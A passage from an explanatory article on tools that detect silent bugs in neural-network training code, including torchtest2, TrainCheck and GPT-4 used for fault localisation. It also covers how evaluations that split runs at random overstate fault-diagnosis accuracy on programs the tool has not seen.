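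According to Gwardys, TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training iteration. Most of the 20 were in distributed training, compilers and frameworks, which are hard for a developer to inspect. But TrainCheck needs good runs of similar programs to learn from, and the developer of a new kind of model may have none.

### Checks before training starts

Some mistakes are visible before training begins. An untrained classifier with ten classes should give each about a tenth of the probability, so its loss should start near −log(0.1), or 2.3. A loss of 9 at the first step means something is wrong with the initial weights or the loss function. TheDeepChecker, a tool described in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), turns a catalogue of common mistakes into conditions like this one and tests them automatically. It checks the data, the initial weights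 and the first loss, then whether the network can learn a single batch, and finally the full training run.

Gwardys's torchtest2 needs only a model and one batch, and runs 18 checks in about a second. One check replaces the first item in the batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for the other items stay the same. It found a bug in GCViT, a model in the widely used image library timm. GCViT divides each image into windows and gives every window some information about its whole image. For two images with two windows each, the information should come from images 1, 1, 2, 2, in that order, but the code supplied 1, 2, 1, 2. Some windows therefore received information about the wrong image, and a prediction depended on which other images were in the batch, which neither the loss nor the accuracy would have shown.

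Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models that the tool had never been run on, and compared it with simpler methods:

| Method | Planted bugs detected | Healthy models with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Watching 100 training steps for known symptoms | 48% | 13% |
| The checks of the original torchtest (2019) | 40% | 24% |
| Training on one batch until the loss falls | 22% | 0% |
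| Running one step and checking for a crash or an infinite loss | 0% | 0% |

Developers often advise each other to train on one batch first. This method's low score makes sense, because a network that ignores half of its input or mixes up the items in a batch can still memorise one batch.

The 78 percent figure is weaker evidence about real bugs, because Gwardys chose the kinds of fault to plant and designed the checks to catch them. For a fairer test, Gwardys examined the 28 PyTorch bugs from Stack Overflow that Shah and colleagues had reproduced with code. Thirteen caused an error, six were really questions, and nine were silent. Only three of those nine were of a kind the tool could detect, as were only three of the 18 silent errors published with TrainCheck, for a total of 6 of 27 real silent bugs. The tool flagged all five that Gwardys managed to rebuild. Most of the bugs it could not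 detect were in the code around the model, including a data pipeline that shuffled the inputs and labels separately and a missing gradient reset like the one in the first section.

### Asking a language model

A language model can read a training program and suggest what is wrong without running it. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with older tools, including DeepDiagnosis and DeepFD, on a benchmark of planted and real faults. The main measure was recall, the share of a program's known faults that a tool identifies.

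The older tools did poorly at first, with an average recall of at most 0.31, partly because the answer key contained only one fix for each program. For example, if a network learns too slowly because its learning rate is too low, the known fix raises the rate. A different optimizer may work just as well, but a tool that suggests it gets no credit. When the researchers searched for alternative fixes that were at least as good and accepted those too, the best older tool's recall rose to 0.61, while GPT-4's was 0.91.

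GPT-4 also repaired more models than any other method, an 82 percent improvement over the second-best. AutoTrainer, the specialised repair tool, often did worse than a program that tried random settings. No method worked consistently on the larger and more complex models.

GPT-4's score may overstate its ability for two reasons. It answered with a numbered list of possible causes, and a long list raises recall even if many of the suggestions are wrong. The real faults also came from Stack Overflow, so GPT-4 may have seen the questions and answers in training. But GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones can run a program, inspect intermediate values and test an idea, as Amazon's agent did in the Plumbline study and as Ekka does for serving software.

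### Diagnosis on unfamiliar programs

A diagnosis tool that learns from examples can score well by recognising the program rather than the fault. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, measured this effect using 5,542 training runs of 38 programs from Stack Overflow with planted faults. The classifier used each run's first five passes through the data to predict which of four types of fault the run contained.

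The usual test splits runs at random, so the classifier trains on other runs of the programs it is tested on. Splitting brain scans by slice instead of by patient is the same mistake. With this split, the classifier got 47 percent right, averaged over the four types. When Jahan tested it only on programs left out of training, it got 28 percent right, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Scores for the methods of DeepFD and a newer tool, DEFault, fell from more than 65 percent to about 32 percent.

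Two further tests support that explanation. A classifier given the same numbers correctly identified which of the 38 programs a run came from in 62 percent of cases, compared with less than 3 percent for guessing. Jahan also shuffled the fault labels among each program's runs, which made the labels meaningless. In a version of the task with six fault types, this lowered accuracy only from 47 to 41 percent, because a classifier that recognises a program can still guess the fault type most often planted in it.

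The four-type gap of 19 points has a wide margin of error, from about 5 to 26 points, because there were only 38 programs. The faults were also artificial, with the weaknesses described earlier. Still, the lower figures are the relevant ones because developers nearly always want to diagnose programs the tool has not seen.

Hand-written rules can't learn to recognise programs, but they raised alarms for every type of fault, which doesn't help anyone tell the types apart. AutoTrainer's rules raised an alarm for 94 percent of the runs, and DeepDiagnosis's rules did so for all of them. These alarms may have been justified, since the runs came from programs with planted faults.

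Some results did carry over to new programs. In 219 runs the loss exploded, and in 211 of these it did so during the first pass through the data. Using measurements from that first pass, a classifier ranked a random exploding run above a random stable one 92 percent of the time, even for programs it had not seen. Adding curvature, a measure of how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, raised this to 98 percent. Jahan also tried a simple rule that stopped any run with extreme curvature, but it carried over poorly. It caught 121 of 179 exploding runs when tested on the programs used to set it up, and only 10 of 179 when each program in turn was left out of the setup and used for testing. It never stopped a healthy run in either test.

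### What the tools cannot reach

Each kind of tool can detect only the faults that affect what it looks at:

| Kind of tool | What it needs | Faults out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Matching bug reports to files (BugLocator and others) | A written report and the source code | Causes outside the project, and bugs nobody has reported |
| Watching training (DeepLocalize, DeepDiagnosis, DeepFD) | A training run | Faults that leave the loss and gradients looking normal, such as an ignored attention mask or test data in the training set |
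| Rules from good runs (TrainCheck) | Correct runs of similar programs | Mistakes that the "good" programs share, poor hyperparameters, wrong labels |
| Checks before training (torchtest2) | A model and one batch | The training loop, the data pipeline, distributed training, compilers |
| A language model that only reads the code | The program's text | Anything the text doesn't show, such as bad data or a faulty GPU |

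None of these tools would detect systematic errors in a hospital's labels, so someone who knows the subject has to look at the data. Automatic checks can narrow the search, but the relabelling of ImageNet showed that they miss many errors.

Code review is harder to assess because Morovati and colleagues measured how often developers ask for it, not how many bugs reviewers catch. The closest thing to a measurement is in the Plumbline study, where reading the code revealed two of the 32 silent problems, including the transposed experts.
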